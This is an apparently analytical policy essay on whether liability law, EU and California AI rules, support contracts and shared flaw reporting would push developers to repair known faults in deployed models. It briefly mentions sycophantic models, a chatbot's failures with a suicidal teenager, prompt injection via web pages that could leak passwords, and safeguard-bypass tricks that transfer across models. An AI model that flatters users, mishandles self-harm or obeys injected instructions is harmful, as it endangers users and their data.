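The Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to those placed before that date. Claude Fable 5.2 came onto the market a month before the cutoff, so the 1985 rules cover it, even though Anthropic will keep it in service until at least November 2027. It is much less certain under those rules that software counts as a product.

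If courts treat each model as a separate product, frequent releases will quickly bring the newest models under the new rules, while older models stay under the 1985 rules until they retire. If courts instead treat ChatGPT as a single product that reached the market in 2022, the 1985 rules could apply for much longer, until OpenAI substantially modified it.

Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee and makes it more dangerous. A repair that only makes a model safer shouldn't qualify, but the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic might have.

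Liability changes *s*, the developer's share of the avoidable harm, and a small increase can be enough to change the developer's decision. In the invented example, the developer waited for the successor because repairing the current model cost $200,000 more and saved it only $168,000, or 20% of the avoidable harm. It would repair the current model if its share were 24%, so compensation that added five percentage points would be enough.

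Compensation also doesn't depend on publicity. A person injured by an old model keeps the same claim after its successor comes out, and can bring it for up to ten years after the product reached the market, long after most models have retired. If the developer's share otherwise fell to 5% at that point, compensation would have to add about 16 percentage points for the developer to repair the current model. But the part of *s* that comes from liability would not shrink.

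### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

American courts are considering claims that a developer knew about faults in its model. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. He had been using GPT-4o through ChatGPT. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations.

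Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, filed the same month, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

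If a claim like this succeeds, the amount the developer owes can depend on what it knew. California allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. The developer could then owe more than the full value of the harm, and a developer that had found a fault and postponed the repair would be the most exposed.

This gives developers a reason to repair known flaws, but also a reason not to record them. Claimants can use system cards as evidence, as well as internal messages saying that a flaw can wait for the next model. The EU rules reduce the incentive not to keep records because liability there doesn't depend on fault. They also let courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. But these measures help only after somebody has sued, and they can't produce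 a test result that the company never recorded.

### Support periods for software

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead requires manufacturers of connected devices and software to deal with security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Manufacturers must also tell buyers the month and year support ends. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

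The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, but the manufacturer has no fixed deadline for producing that remedy.

The Act covers a product's remote computing only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed that computing or had somebody design it. The ChatGPT app on a phone and the OpenAI servers behind it should therefore fall under the Act together. If a toy sends questions to another company's model, the Act doesn't cover that model as part of the toy, because the toy maker didn't develop it. The toy maker must still take care that the components it buys don't make the toy insecure. A business that calls a model directly through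 an API is probably buying a cloud service, which a separate EU law covers.

The Act also concerns cybersecurity, which is only part of AI safety. A flaw that lets a hidden instruction on a web page make a model reveal a user's passwords could well count as a vulnerability, but flattery and bad advice about self-harm do not.

One provision lets companies fix only their newest version if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without extra spending on the hardware or software around it. Mozilla could easily meet that condition with Firefox, but AI developers mostly couldn't, because their customers often have to retest their products and rewrite instructions before they switch. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer fix only its newest model only if it made switching cheap, for example by paying for some of the testing or charging no more for the new model.

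The five-year minimum would work poorly for AI models, because the support period may be shorter when a product's expected use is shorter. One of the Act's recitals mentions subscription software that stops working when the subscription ends. A model planned for one year of service might therefore need only one year of support, though that would still be more than Anthropic now promises for Fable 5.

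### What AI laws require after release

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers that broke them faced no fines for the first year. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

The EU could not fine developers until a year after their duties began, which is a long time for a leading model to stay available. Claude Opus 4.1 came out three days after the duties began and was retired three days after fines became possible. GPT-5 will have been in OpenAI's API for 131 days of the enforcement period when it shuts down on 11 December. The EU can still penalize a developer for what it did earlier, but an order to correct a retired model would protect nobody.

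The Act gave developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 delayed many of the Act's other rules but did not change this date, as the current text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

Few of the older hosted models will last that long. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns includes seven snapshots of text models from before August 2025: two of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o3-pro. All seven will shut down by 14 January 2027, at least 200 days before the deadline. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 more than a year before the deadline.

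The extra two years effectively exempt these models. The deadline could still matter for Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic has kept available to some users, for old OpenAI models that still run on dedicated capacity, and for downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 3.3.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duty to reduce risk covers a model's use as well as its development, so it continues after release.

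The Code of Practice gives developers that have signed it between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. But the Code gives them less legal certainty than an official technical standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that only a standard creates a presumption that a developer has complied, and that the European Commission hasn't yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

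The Act comes closest to requiring developers to repair known misbehavior in a much narrower area. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children, unless the systems have adequate safeguards, including measures to "correct observed or reported misuse". A developer that learns that users are getting around its filter therefore can't simply wait for the next model. The ban may not cover systems that were already on sale, because it prohibits developers from placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

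The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order corrections to the AI systems it supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model. The Office can impose a penalty for each day the developer fails to make the corrections, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. OpenAI took in roughly $50 million a day in late 2025, so its limit would be about $2.5 million a day, more than eight times the cost of the entire fix in the invented example. However, the Office can only enforce duties in the Act, which does not include a general duty to repair every known fault.

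Some of the Act's transition rules may discourage repairs. From 2 December 2027, strict requirements will apply to AI systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment. A system already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority is meant to use it. A company whose recruitment tool runs on an old model could keep the exemption by leaving the tool as it is. If replacing the model counted as a significant change, moving to a safer one would bring the whole tool under the new requirements. This would increase *C* in the formula for the customers who ought to move.

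A more helpful change applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into one of these high-risk systems. The original provider will have to tell that company about the system's known limitations and "failure modes", unless it has clearly stated that nobody may use the system in that way.

California's SB 53 is narrower than the EU Act. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the misbehavior described in system cards wouldn't qualify as a critical incident, and SB 53 doesn't set a support period or a deadline for repairs.

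The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so it has little effect on *s*. The law also requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an old one. A major repair could therefore require a new report, which would make the repair slightly more expensive.

### Paying to keep an old model

Customers can sometimes pay to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI doesn't publish a price for running a retired model on dedicated capacity. As far as its public terms show, the fee covers continued service, with no promise to fix faults in the model.

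The fee for Microsoft's paid Windows 10 program buys only security fixes, and the computers keep running without it. By contrast, a hosted model stops when the developer turns it off, so the customer's first concern is to keep it running, and the developer can charge for that without offering any repairs.

Extended service raises *U*, which gives the developer somewhat more reason to fix the model. The effect is probably small, because few customers will buy dedicated capacity and a repair costs the same no matter how few people use the model. If the developer decides against a repair, the paid extension only exposes users to the model's flaws for longer.

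A long-term-support model would combine the two kinds of payment. The developer would choose one model every year or so, keep it in service for perhaps three years, and promise to fix serious faults during that time, much as Mozilla does with its extended support releases. Most customers who want stability could then share one old model. The developer would have fewer versions to repair, and it would be worth building filters and tests for the one that remained.

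In the invented example, a payment of just over $32,000 would lead the developer to make the repair now instead of in the successor. The repair would prevent $672,000 of harm to customers and other people, so together they would gain by paying. But the money would be hard to collect, because each customer would rather have another one pay, and some of the people at risk aren't customers. Including the cost of support in the price of every request would make all customers contribute, but not the other people at risk.

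Unlike Mozilla, an AI developer would have to retrain the version it supports, even though customers would have chosen that version because they didn't want its behavior to change. A workable contract would probably promise external safeguards immediately and, separately, retrained weights as a new snapshot that customers could test before switching. The developer would also need the right to end service early if neither measure brought a serious fault under control.

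Customers may not adopt the repaired snapshot even when it is free. In *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 US organizations that used Apache, a web server with free updates, between 2000 and 2018. Among those with a severe security flaw, 76% hadn't installed the available fix after six months.

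Organizations that used cloud hosting updated faster, and those with complicated websites updated more slowly. Organizations didn't update faster when they learned that an update fixed a severe flaw. A support contract that merely offers customers a repaired snapshot would probably leave many of them on the faulty one. The developer could instead make the repaired snapshot the default and let customers who aren't ready ask for a few more weeks.

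### Reporting flaws that several models share

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system often have nowhere suitable to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

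The last proposal, passing reports of flaws to all developers, matters most when models have short lives. A trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on models from several developers, and presumably on later models from the same one, so a report sent to one company about one model may leave the others unprotected. Sharing reports would also restore some of the pressure that software vendors feel when a rival's patch reveals a flaw in their own product.

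Faster reporting raises *U* because a developer that learns of a fault earlier can protect more uses. In the invented example, each day of earlier repair prevents $10,000 of harm. If the developer learned of the fault from an outside report on day 24 instead of day 40, the avoidable harm would reach $1 million and the developer's share $200,000, which is just enough to make repairing the current model as attractive as waiting.

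Murciano-Goroff and his co-authors point out that forcing vendors to disclose flaws may also make security worse if users are slow to install the fixes, because attackers can act on the information immediately. They suggest that it may be better to release updates with less detail about the flaws they fix. For AI models, this is a good reason to send the full report privately to developers and the platforms that host their models, and to tell customers only which versions the flaw affects and what protection they have.

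A repair deadline would be more practical if developers could meet it without retraining the model. Within 30 days, for example, the developer would have to retrain the model, block the fault with a filter, move customers to a version without the fault, or withdraw the model. The deadline could be much shorter for severe faults. Requiring retraining would make little sense, because the developer may release a newer model before any deadline long enough for retraining has passed.

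Such a deadline would also have to apply to the fault rather than to each model. If it restarted with every release, a developer that released a model every two months could carry the same fault through several models without ever missing a 90-day deadline. If it instead ran from the first report and covered every model in service, the developer could meet it by releasing a successor only if the successor was free of the fault and customers had moved to it in time.

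### Whether developers would retire models sooner

A developer can escape many of these duties by offering fewer models. If every old model brings legal risk, reports and support costs, the cheapest response may be to shut it down as soon as its successor is out. Customers would then have less time to prepare, and Kim's study of code on GitHub found that most already deal with a retirement after it has happened.

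The strength of this effect depends on the kind of duty. Liability grows with the harm a model does. In the invented example, the unrepaired model causes $690,000 of harm after its successor comes out. A developer liable for 25% of this would pay $172,500, but if it earned even a tenth of a cent per request, it would make $690,000 by keeping the model in service. It would retire the model early only if the fault were about four times as harmful. In that case, early retirement is more likely to be the right decision.

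Fixed duties, such as a yearly report or a full set of tests, cost about the same for a harmless old model with few users as for a dangerous one with many. They would lead companies to retire the models that earn least, whether or not those models do any harm. Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring a single review of all the models a company has in service, like the one Anthropic already does in its risk reports.

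Neither kind of duty makes the developer pay for the software it breaks by retiring a model. A minimum notice period would correct that, provided the developer could shorten it for a serious fault and had to explain why.

Developers might also release new models less often, for example if each one needed a long legal review. Each model would then remain the newest for longer, so repairing it would be more worthwhile. But improvements would reach people later, and some are large. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed much less reckless behavior than Mythos 5, which came out less than three months earlier. A rule that delayed Mythos 5.1 by six months would have helped only if it had also led Anthropic to repair Mythos 5.
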